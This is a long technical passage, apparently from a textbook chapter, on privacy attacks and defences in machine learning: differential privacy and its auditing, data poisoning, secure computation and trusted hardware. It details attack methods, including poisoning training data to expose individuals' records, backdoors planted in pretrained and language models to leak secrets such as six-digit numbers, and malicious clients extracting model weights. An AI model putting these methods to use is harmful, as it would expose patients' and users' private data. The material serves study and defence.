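Differential privacy with ε = 1 holds an attacker to little better than chance in the cases that matter most, but at ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 20 raised the probability that a patient was a member from 1% to 17%. With ε = 1 the ratio cannot exceed 2.72, so the same attacker could raise that probability to at most 2.7%.

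The bound also restricts stronger attacks. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the training set certainly cannot extract it.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies the ordinary training step:

1. The program puts each record in the batch independently, with a small probability q.
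2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.1 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the parameters as usual.

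Clipping ensures that one record changes the sum of gradients by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size, so both are needed. They probably interfere most with learning from unusual records. A photograph of a rare lesion next to a tattoo, for example, tends to produce a large gradient, which clipping shortens, and few other photographs produce gradients in the same direction to outweigh the noise.

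Each training step leaks a little information, so the program has to account for all of them. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues note in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) that adding up the ε of every step gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, which guarantees nothing. Better accounting proves a value below 10 for the same training run, partly because independent noise partially cancels across steps. If a record shifts each step by 0.1 standard deviations of the noise, 100 steps shift the total by 10 times one step's standard deviation. The standard deviation of the total noise also grows tenfold, so the overall shift is 1 standard deviation. Random batches help too, because a record affects only the steps whose batch includes it.

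In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show that the division in the last step can weaken the guarantee if the divisor depends on the data. If one extra record changes the divisor from 10 to 11, the noise becomes about 9% smaller. Nobody could detect that in one parameter, but an attacker who sees thousands of parameters can estimate the noise level and infer that the batch held an extra record. Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published implementations, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis permits. The audits used small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most.

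### Who adds the noise, and whose data it protects

In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the real records and adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it.

Suppose a researcher asks 100,000 patients whether they have had melanoma. Under a local protocol called randomised response, each patient gives the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%. The ratio 55/45 corresponds to ε = 0.2. If a share p of the patients have had melanoma, the expected share of "yes" answers is s = 0.45 + 0.10p, so the researcher estimates

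p = (s − 0.45) / 0.10.

The random error in this estimate is typically about 1.6 percentage points. If a trusted collector counted the true answers and added noise to the total, with the same ε, the error would typically be about 7 people, or 0.007 percentage points. The local version is far less accurate, but it doesn't require people to trust the collector.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each photograph is a record, removing one multiplies the probabilities by at most e^ε, and removing k of them multiplies the probabilities by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. At ε = 1, a patient with five photographs therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 5. The hospitals could instead treat all of a patient's photographs as one record and clip their combined gradient, but this would require more noise for the same ε. Hiding whether a whole hospital took part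 would be harder still, since the noise would have to mask about a third of the data.

A similar problem arises when a dataset includes relatives, because removing one patient's genetic data still leaves a sibling's. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) states that an attacker's advantage can be very large when records depend on one another.

### What it costs in accuracy

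When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, the 1-billion-parameter model was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Wang and colleagues still used it as their example of such a model in May 2026. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences to dilute the added noise. The table compares it with two models trained without differential privacy.

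| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of its gap to Gemma 3 may come from its use of Gemma 2's older training recipe rather than from differential privacy. But VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training passages when prompted with their first 50 tokens, whereas every Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some.

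VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. The model's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. By group privacy, ε rises to 14 for a sequence that appears seven times, so the guarantee hardly protects it. The guarantee gives no protection against the model learning a rumour about someone that is repeated on hundreds of web pages.

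Developers can also start from an ordinary pretrained model and use differential privacy only in fine-tuning. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains, for image generators, that such a model has less to learn from the private data and so performs better at the same ε. Private fine-tuning can still reduce accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters classified news topics with 92.6% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.1% at ε = 3. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 78.9%. Loosening the guarantee to ε = 8 recovered less than one percentage point on either test. Private fine-tuning also does not protect the people in the pretraining data, whose text the model may already have memorised.

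### Auditing the claim

An audit uses the membership bound in reverse. The auditor plants a record, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs a membership attack on them. The results show that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The auditor replaces both rates with cautious estimates to allow for chance, which limits how large an ε the audit can establish. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculate that even a perfect attack over 500 pairs of training runs can establish only ε ≥ 4.54 with 99% confidence. They planted poisoned records because an attacker can design these to leave a detectable mark despite the clipping.

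Tramèr and colleagues audited an implementation of a new method, backpropagation clipping, and found it faulty. The method had reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times lower than earlier methods. They gave one digit a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack identified 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second as trained with the altered digit. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives could have only about 215 true positives. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

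The error occurred because the program divided by the batch size twice. It clipped gradients that it had already divided by the number of records in the batch, then divided the clipping limit by that number again when it calculated the noise. With batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's inventors accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, but the correction makes the model much less accurate. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the original claim.

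Training a large model even a hundred times is infeasible, so newer audits use a single run. They decide at random whether to include each of many planted records in the training data, then measure how well an attack can tell which were included. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, note that planted records can mask one another, and choose them to reduce this effect. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, get more information from each planted record by using its full score instead of a yes-or-no guess. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 8, they measured about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods.

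In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) audit language models by planting unusual but realistic texts, written by a model, in the training data. Because these texts contain nobody's data, the auditor can repeat them to test how well training protects a secret that several records share. They also audit synthetic data, such as artificial medical notes that a hospital might release instead of a model. To do this, they fine-tune a second model on the synthetic data and test whether it favours the planted texts.

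Inspecting a program's internal values can reveal errors that an attack would miss. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran 12 open-source libraries on neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and found 13 violations. One library took its list of possible labels from the data. If only one patient in a dataset has a rare diagnosis, seeing that diagnosis among the model's answers reveals that the patient's record was in the data, however much noise the training adds. Another library ran two analyses but counted the privacy loss from only one, so the real ε was twice the reported value.

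An audit refutes a claimed limit if it finds a leak above that limit, but finding none does not confirm the claim, because the attack may have been too weak.

### Why measured leakage is usually lower

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, audited models as an outsider would, with access only to the finished model.

| Model | Batch size | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
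| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned on conversations | 2,048 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned on conversations | 512 | 26 | 2.0 |

The proved value more than tripled for Gemma 2 while the measured one hardly changed, partly because the proof assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model. Agrawal and colleagues gave their auditor the noisy gradient at every step, which largely explains why they measured 6.7 at the same proved ε of 8. The proof must also hold for the worst possible dataset, whereas in a real dataset the other records add further variation.

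The formula itself is also loose. Nasr and colleagues give the example of Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 23%, the membership bound allows a true-positive rate of 63%, but no attack on this noise can exceed about 31%. An auditor who measured only at that false-positive rate would report ε = 0.3, even with the best possible attack.

The hospitals could not simply advertise the measured value. Steinke and colleagues constructed artificial datasets that made the final model store a trace of every training step, and their audit then matched the proved ε. They consider such datasets unlikely in practice, but a better attack on ordinary data remains possible. In federated learning the server sees the intermediate models, and Nasr and colleagues found that an auditor with this access can reach the proved value even on natural datasets.

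### A limit on poisoning

Group privacy also limits poisoning, because an attacker who changes k records produces a dataset that is k steps away from the clean one. In the pure case, for any set S of models the attacker would like,

Pr[M(poisoned data) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(clean data) ∈ S].

For ten records at ε = 0.5, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Suppose that training on clean data has a 0.01% chance of producing a classifier that calls one particular malignant lesion benign. Ten poisoned photographs can raise this chance to at most about 1.5%, however the attacker designs them. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use this limit in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to show that an attacker needs at least (ln τ)/ε records to multiply a probability by τ. Raising the chance from 0.01% to 50% would therefore take at least 18 photographs.

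When δ is above zero, the limit has an extra term, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten records (k = 10) at ε = 0.5, this term is 227δ, which is negligible if δ is small enough.

The protection disappears quickly as k grows. Twenty records at ε = 0.5 give a factor of about 22,000, which is no limit in this example. VaultGemma's ε of 2 gives no useful guarantee against the 250 documents that sufficed to plant a gibberish backdoor in language models. Keeping the factor at 148 for that many documents would require ε = 0.02. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks achieved less than the theoretical bound allows, so private training may resist poisoning better than the bound guarantees, or their attacks may have been weak.

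The limit also assumes that the attacker changes only the records, not the training procedure. In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can break this assumption by skipping the clipping and sending whatever update it likes.

### How local privacy helps a poisoner

Local differential privacy can make poisoning easier. In the melanoma survey, the researcher divides by 0.10 to recover an estimate from the randomised answers, which also multiplies the effect of a lie by ten. Suppose 20% of the 100,000 patients have had melanoma, and an attacker controls 5,000 of those who have not. If the 5,000 pretend to have had it but randomise their answers as instructed, the estimate rises to 25%. If they skip the randomisation and all send "yes", it rises to 47.5%. The researcher cannot pick out the liars, because any patient might send "yes".

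Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness extends beyond randomised response to any local protocol without back-and-forth communication. If m of n participants are corrupt, they can shift the estimate by the order of m/(εn). When the protocol estimates how often people use each of d words, the shift is of the order of m√d/(εn). With 10,000 words and ε = 1, corrupting roughly 1% of participants could make the result worthless.

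A smaller ε protects honest participants better but gives dishonest ones more influence. To limit that influence, Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that each device runs the genuine randomisation program, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted collector. They also found that protocols that are equally accurate when all participants are honest differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

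### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy hides the contribution of one record, so it does not prevent property inference, such as working out what share of the hospitals' photographs show malignant lesions. It also does not hide general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction either. A clinic can copy a privately trained linear model with d + 1 queries, the same number as for any other linear model. Since the copy is computed only from the model's answers, it has the same privacy guarantee for the patients, but the clinic now has a copy of the hospitals' model.

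Noise added during training also does not limit how much an altered photograph can change the finished classifier's predictions. Ma and colleagues point out that, to protect against altered inputs, defences of this kind have to randomise the predictions instead, as randomised smoothing does.

Finally, the guarantee begins only once somebody has added the noise. In the central version, the party that runs the training sees every photograph, as does anyone who breaks into its computers. In federated learning, a server that adds the noise itself first receives the exact updates. The hospitals could each add enough noise to protect their own update, but this would make the model much less accurate. Or each could add a third of the required noise variance and rely on secure aggregation to reveal only the sum. But if hospitals A and B tell the server what noise they added, the server can subtract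 it, leaving only a third of the required variance to protect C's patients.

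## Secure computation with dishonest participants

The most accurate form of differential privacy needs a trusted party that sees every photograph. The three hospitals have no such party, but they can use secure computation instead to train the classifier, or run it for a clinic, without revealing the photographs. The level of protection depends on what the participants put into the computation and what it outputs.

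### Three ways to compute on hidden data

Multiparty computation usually begins with secret sharing. Suppose hospital A has 12 melanoma patients, hospital B has 20, and A wants to add the two counts without revealing its own. A splits 12 into three random numbers that add up to it, such as 5, 9 and −2, and sends one to each of three servers. B splits its 20 into 8, −3 and 15 and does the same. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 13, 6 and 13, and the total is 32. As in secure aggregation, the shares come from a huge range in which numbers wrap around, so even two servers together learn nothing about the 12.

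Training also requires multiplication, which the servers cannot do on their shares alone. One standard method prepares shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, before the data arrives. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. Then

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

With x = 12, y = 20, a = 7 and b = 15, both d and e are 5, and the formula gives 105 + 75 + 35 + 25 = 240. Each server can compute its share of this sum because it only has to add its shares and multiply them by the known values d and e. Curved functions are harder to compute. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) tested protocols that replace the function that turns a score into a probability with a three-piece approximation.

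Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, encrypting a number means adding a secret key to it. With the keys 100 and 300, the values 12 and 20 become 112 and 320. The server adds these to get 432, and whoever has the keys subtracts their sum, 400, to get 32. Real schemes also support multiplication, so a server can run a neural network on an encrypted photograph, though much more slowly than on an unencrypted one.

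Protected hardware, also known as a trusted execution environment, relies on the processor instead. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program or virtual machine so that the computer's operator cannot read it. In a step called attestation, it also signs a statement of which software is running, which the hospitals can check before they send any photographs. This avoids most of the overhead of cryptography, but the hospitals have to trust the processor.

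### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define security by comparison with an ideal world. There, every party hands its input to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the agreed function and returns only the agreed output. In the definition that Chaudhari and colleagues use, a protocol π is secure if for every attacker A on the protocol there is a simulator S, dealing only with the trusted party F, such that no observer Z can tell the two situations apart:

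REAL[Z, A, π] ≈ IDEAL[Z, S, F].

The simulator is given only the inputs and outputs of the parties that the attacker controls. If it can still produce messages that look like those of the real protocol, the attacker learns no more from the real messages than an ideal trusted party would have told those parties. A proof of this kind holds for a stated number of corrupt parties, which are either semi-honest or malicious. *SecMoE* (2026) applies the same definition to prediction, where one party has the model and the other has the input.

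However, the output itself may leak information about the inputs. If A and B use a perfectly secure protocol to compute their total of 32, A can subtract its own 12 to learn B's number. A could do the same if a trusted party computed the total. Anyone can work out in advance what a simple function like this one leaks, but a classifier's leak includes whatever a membership attack can find.

The trusted party also accepts whatever input it receives. Cryptographers let a malicious party replace its input even in the ideal world, so poisoning does not violate even the strongest version of the guarantee. Chaudhari and colleagues split training data among 20 owners and let an attacker control one of them. A backdoor worked every time, and an attack on chosen inputs succeeded more than 83% of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests detected neither attack. Secret sharing makes such attacks harder to catch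 because nobody can check the records for suspicious ones.

### Poisoning the data to read other people's records

A participant can also choose its input so that the output leaks more about everyone else. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, describe this as a privacy game with an added poisoning step:

1. The challenger draws a training set D and a secret target z from a set of possibilities U.
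2. The attacker, who knows U but not z, adds poisoned records to the training set.
3. The challenger trains a model on D, the poisoned records and z.
4. The attacker queries the finished model and guesses z.

For membership inference, U has two elements, a particular photograph and no photograph. For extraction, U might contain every possible card number. The attacker adds records once and takes no other part in the training.

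The attacker needs to maximise the target's influence, meaning the difference that its presence makes to the model. If the attacker instead made the model memorise the target, for instance by planting many correctly labelled copies of it, the model would be confident about the photograph whether or not a hospital had also supplied it, and the attacker could not tell which was the case.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training photographs and labels a new one by a majority vote of the three most similar. Suppose hospital C wants to know whether the other hospitals have a certain photograph of a malignant lesion. It adds three copies to the training data: an exact copy labelled malignant, an exact copy labelled benign, and a slightly altered copy labelled benign. It then has the classifier label the original photograph.

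| | The three nearest photographs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the data | The target (malignant), copy (malignant), copy (benign) | Malignant, 2 to 1 |
| Target not in the data | Copy (malignant), copy (benign), altered copy (benign) | Benign, 2 to 1 |

With the three planted photographs in place, the target breaks the tie, so C is right every time, provided no other photograph is as close as the altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, for some records, an attacker who did not poison the data could do no better than guess.

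Mislabelling also works on neural networks, although they have no such exact tie to break. The attacker plants several copies of the target with the same wrong label. The model learns that label, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that noticeably pulls the model back towards the correct label. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, models gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and between 0% and 2.4% for the rest.

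Tramèr and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack, with 128 models, on 250 randomly chosen pictures. Adding eight poisoned copies of a picture to a training set of about 25,000 raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of candidates were members, about 86% of the flagged pictures would be members, up from 41%. The models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the training set contained up to 4,000 mislabelled pictures for all the targets together, so an attack on one patient would be much harder to notice. The attacker doesn't need the exact picture, since using a similar one reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

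The attack does the most harm to people who were safest before. Four poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43% among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to attack. Hundreds of similar photographs therefore no longer protect a patient with an ordinary mole. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs, because a single loss threshold, with no shadow models, works nearly as well once the attacker has planted 16 copies.

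The same idea extends to other secrets. In records of people's incomes, 16 poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate for inferring a person's gender from 1% to 30%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than imputation. For language models, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker ranked all million possibilities by how much more probability the target model assigned them than other models did. Poisoning reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a number from 9,018 to 230. To achieve this, the attacker had to choose the text that came before the secret and plant it 64 more times, followed by zeros. An attacker who knew this text but could not choose it gained less.

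When a few hospitals train a model together, one of them may supply a large part of the data, which allows a broader attack. Tramèr and colleagues gave an attacker half of a training set of 25,000 pictures. The attacker gave all 12,500 of its pictures the same label, which made most of the victim's pictures look like outliers. The true-positive rate across all the victim's data rose from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The false-positive rate needed to find half of the victim's pictures fell from 24% to 3%. This attack is weaker per record than a targeted one, but the attacker doesn't have to choose targets in advance.

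Limiting the loss that any one example can contribute weakened the targeted attack but had no effect on the untargeted one. Differential privacy would limit both, because its bound holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. A multiparty protocol alone prevents neither attack, since the attacker follows the protocol exactly.

### Traps in a pretrained model and in the loss

An attacker can act even earlier by publishing a pretrained model with a privacy backdoor, which makes the model leak the data later used to fine-tune it. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoning a pretrained model can strengthen membership inference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes violating privacy among the aims of attackers who tamper with models before fine-tuning.

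The gradient rule that exposes records in federated learning could also be used to make a model store a record. Suppose an attacker sets up a neuron that very few records activate and that switches off after one training step. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on its own computers, with nobody else observing, and the neuron's weights change by (−0.06, 0.02, −0.10) and its bias by −0.02. Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can divide the weight changes by the bias change to recover the patient's record, (3, −1, 5).

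*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack on secrets that the attacker has never seen. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as "SSN number for Alice is", and plants about 100 copies of it with random numbers. The attack needs training to raise the loss on these decoys while the victim's record lowers it for the true number, which then sits in a sharp dip in the loss. The zeros in *Truth Serum* worked in a similar way. In the strongest version, the attacker controls the loss function and reverses the training step for the decoys. In the data-only version, the attacker puts a few calculated tokens in front of each decoy so that an ordinary training step has much the same effect.

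Poisoning the data alone gave between 54% and 100% of 100 planted secrets a probability above one half, depending on the model. In federated learning, one malicious client among ten achieved this for 83% to 100% of the secrets. Using 500 decoys for a secret worked less well than using 100. The models made many passes over their data (20 in the experiments without federation), far more than in pretraining.

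The paper also reports an attack that bypasses differential privacy. In that experiment, the differential privacy guarantee covered one training record, and the paper gives no δ. The attacker controlled the loss function during training and could later query the model's loss on any candidate number. The attack scores a candidate by how much the loss rises when some of its digits change. The table shows the results for one secret in the smallest GPT-2.

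| ε | Model's loss on new text | Score of the true number, in standard deviations above the average decoy | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The attack identified the number only where ε was infinite, which means that differential privacy gave no guarantee. At ε = 10 and ε = 100 the true number scored below the average decoy, so its place in the top 100 is little evidence of a leak. The guarantee covers everything that anyone can compute from the model, including the shape of the loss surface, although Al Mamun and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not limit that shape. Their results do show that clipping with a token amount of noise is no defence. They also show that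 more noise made this small model much worse, as its loss without poisoning rose from 0.68 with the least noise tested to 4.77 at ε = 10.

### Voting instead of training together

*SafeNet* offers a defence for joint training that changes what the hospitals compute. Each data owner trains a model on its own data, then secret-shares the model and some test records with the servers. The servers discard models that do badly on the pooled test records. To classify a new input, they run the remaining models under multiparty computation and return the majority answer.

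This is a partitioned ensemble in which each owner's data forms one part, so a dishonest owner can corrupt only one vote, however much of their data they alter. A vote of 15 to 5 among 20 owners is safe against four corrupt owners. The same separation should stop the attack in *Truth Serum*, because no model is trained on both the planted records and the target. It does not stop ordinary membership inference from the votes.

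Chaudhari and colleagues found that the ensemble withstood backdoor and targeted attacks with up to 9 of 20 owners corrupt. For one neural network, training was 39 times faster than under a four-party protocol and took 36 times less communication, because most of the computation happened outside the cryptographic protocol. However, every model has to run for every prediction, and each learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, single owners' models averaged 54.0% accuracy, the ensemble reached 62.8%, and a model fine-tuned on the combined data reached 65%.

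The defence works less well with three hospitals than with twenty. Suppose each honest hospital's model is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and hospital C always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is right only when A and B are both right, which is 81% of the time, so either A or B would do better alone. *SafeNet* can also add noise to the votes to give each owner's whole dataset differential privacy. At ε = 1 for each prediction, the noise in each count is typically about two votes, which would often change the result of a vote among three. The privacy losses add up over repeated predictions.

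### Clients who cheat during encrypted prediction

Once the classifier is trained, a clinic may want a prediction without showing the hospitals its photograph, and the hospitals want to keep their parameters secret. Many fast protocols for this assume that the clinic is semi-honest. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can use such a protocol to extract the model.

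A neural network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions, often one that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In the attacked protocols, the client and the server hold shares that add up to each intermediate value. Suppose a value is −3, where the client's share is 5 and the server's is −8. The nonlinear function normally turns −3 into 0, so the client can learn nothing about it from later layers. A cheating client submits 105 instead of 5. The value becomes 97, which passes through unchanged, and the client then subtracts 100 from its new share, which restores the value to −3.

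The client has thereby removed the nonlinear function from the network, leaving a linear system that it can solve with enough queries, as with an ordinary linear model. Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovered the weights exactly, even in much deeper networks. The attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack through ordinary queries, so the protocol intended to protect the model makes it easier to steal.

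Returning only a label does not prevent this kind of attack. *SEEK* (2022) extracts parameters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from labels alone, using fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average. The network has more than 11 million parameters, so copying all of them could still take hundreds of millions of queries. Altering intermediate values also helps with evasion. In *RobPI* (2026), a malicious client changes a model's prediction with three to eight times fewer queries than the best attacks on unencrypted services.

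To keep the client from changing its shares, *Muse* has the server attach to each share s a tag, α·s + β, where only the server knows α and β. With α = 7 and β = 4, the share 5 has the tag 39. To submit 105 instead, the client would need the tag 739, which it can find only by guessing α, and in practice α comes from an enormous range. For the nonlinear steps, the client evaluates an encrypted circuit using a set of keys that match its share, and a further protocol releases those keys only if the share is valid.

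Once the client has its photograph ready, *Muse* is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead comes from an earlier preparatory phase, which needs about 20 times as much communication. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) soon reduced *Muse*'s communication by a factor of 23 to 29 with the same protection, so overhead is no longer a strong reason to assume honest clients. Neither system prevents ordinary model extraction, which relies on queries that even a trusted party would answer.

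Both systems assume that the server follows the protocol. Dong, Weng and colleagues point out that a server may run a worse model than it should. Some services have a third party do the computing and require keys from both the client and the model's owner to decrypt the result. According to *SONNI* (2025), a dishonest third-party server can return the model's encrypted parameters in place of the prediction, and the owner would never notice. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) protects against malicious parties with less overhead by reintroducing a small trusted party, a helper that must follow the protocol and collude with nobody.

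### Physical attacks on protected hardware

The hospitals could avoid most of this cryptography by renting a protected machine in a data centre. In 2025 several teams showed that someone who can open such a machine can defeat the protection. Researchers at KU Leuven spent less than €50 building Battering RAM, a module that extracts data from protected servers. Battering RAM and WireTap, another attack from that year, worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

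TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended such attacks to DDR5 memory and therefore to the newest protected machines. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). It sits between a memory chip and its slot and records all the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but an attacker can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to predictable contents. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from machines with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, on which many models run. An attacker who forges attestation could trick the hospitals into sending their photographs to an unprotected machine.

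The manufacturers had already excluded these attacks from their threat models. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel still treats such physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that this hardware is supposed to withstand physical access. He is right about the hospitals if they bought the protection because they do not trust the data centre, whose staff can open the machine. The exclusion matters less if they own the machine and fear only outside intruders.

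In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026) presented a device that makes memory ignore selected writes. It causes an error in the command to the memory module and suppresses the warning, so the processor continues as if the new value were stored and later reads the old one. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly and the processor cannot check whether it is current. The researchers used the device to forge attestation on Intel's TDX. The attack also requires control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), which a dishonest operator already has.

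Other attacks need no physical access, so the hardware is meant to resist them. *Mior* (2026) redirects the reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections are never set up, so the software that manages the virtual machines can read and change their contents. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD gave that flaw an official vulnerability number. The hospitals would have to rely on locks, guards and the honesty of the data centre's staff to protect against the physical attacks.

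## Why the attacker is modelled before the protocol

Intel and AMD excluded physical attacks from the threat models of their protected hardware. If the three hospitals rented such hardware because they distrusted a data centre's staff, they would have chosen a protection before asking whom it had to stop. The claim that a designer should model the attacker first rests on four premises:

1. A claim that a system is private has a definite meaning only relative to what an attacker can see and do.
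2. Tests with weak attackers make unsafe systems look safe.
3. Attacks and defences of different classes interact, so a defence against one attack can help another.
4. Assumptions about the attacker are costly to change once the protocol exists.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, published in 2020, was meant to provide much of what the hospitals want. Each hospital could release disguised photographs, and anyone could train an accurate model on them without seeing the originals. The scheme won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize.

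To encode a private picture x_1, InstaHide mixes it with another private picture x_2 and k − 2 public pictures, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random:

e = σ ∘ (λ_1x_1 + λ_2x_2 + λ_3p_1 + … + λ_kp_{k−2}).

The pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the random weights λ sum to 1. The mask σ holds a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, and ∘ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. InstaHide also mixes the labels of the two private pictures, using weights λ_1 and λ_2. Its inventors argued that breaking the scheme takes computation on the order of |P|^k, where |P| is the number of public pictures available. They set a public challenge with k = 6, releasing 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures. Since every encoding contains two private pictures, each private picture went into about 100 encodings.

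Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100 pictures in under an hour. Their attack has five steps:

1. *Remove the signs.* The absolute value of both 0.3 and −0.3 is 0.3, so taking absolute values cancels the random flipping.
2. *Find encodings that share a private picture.* The researchers encoded pictures of their own and trained a neural network to recognise such pairs. It was right for 91% of new pairs.
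3. *Group the encodings.* They compared all pairs and picked out 100 groups whose members resembled one another, one for each private picture. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96%. They then assigned every encoding to two groups.
4. *Read the weights from the labels.* The mixed labels reveal λ_1 and λ_2, unless both pictures have the same label. In that case the researchers assumed equal weights.
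5. *Solve for the pictures.* Suppose three private pictures have the unknown values A, B and C at one pixel. If equal mixtures of A and B, A and C, and B and C give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the only solution is A = 0.6, B = 0.4 and C = 0.2. In the real attack, the public pictures add noise, which largely averages out over 100 encodings.

InstaHide's inventors expected two of its settings to increase security, but neither helped. Mixing in more public pictures made the attack work better, because a sum of many pictures looks more like plain noise. Releasing only one encoding of each picture prevents the grouping, but Carlini and colleagues had another attack for that case that requires the public pictures. When each encoding contained three public pictures, this attack identified all three 69% of the time and could then subtract them from the mixture.

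InstaHide had a threat model that included even an attacker with the public pictures. The mistake was to estimate security from only one method of attack. A threat model should state what the attacker sees and what must stay secret, and leave the method open. For example, a designer could claim that nobody who sees two encodings can tell whether they share a private picture. The network in step 2 would have immediately disproved that claim.

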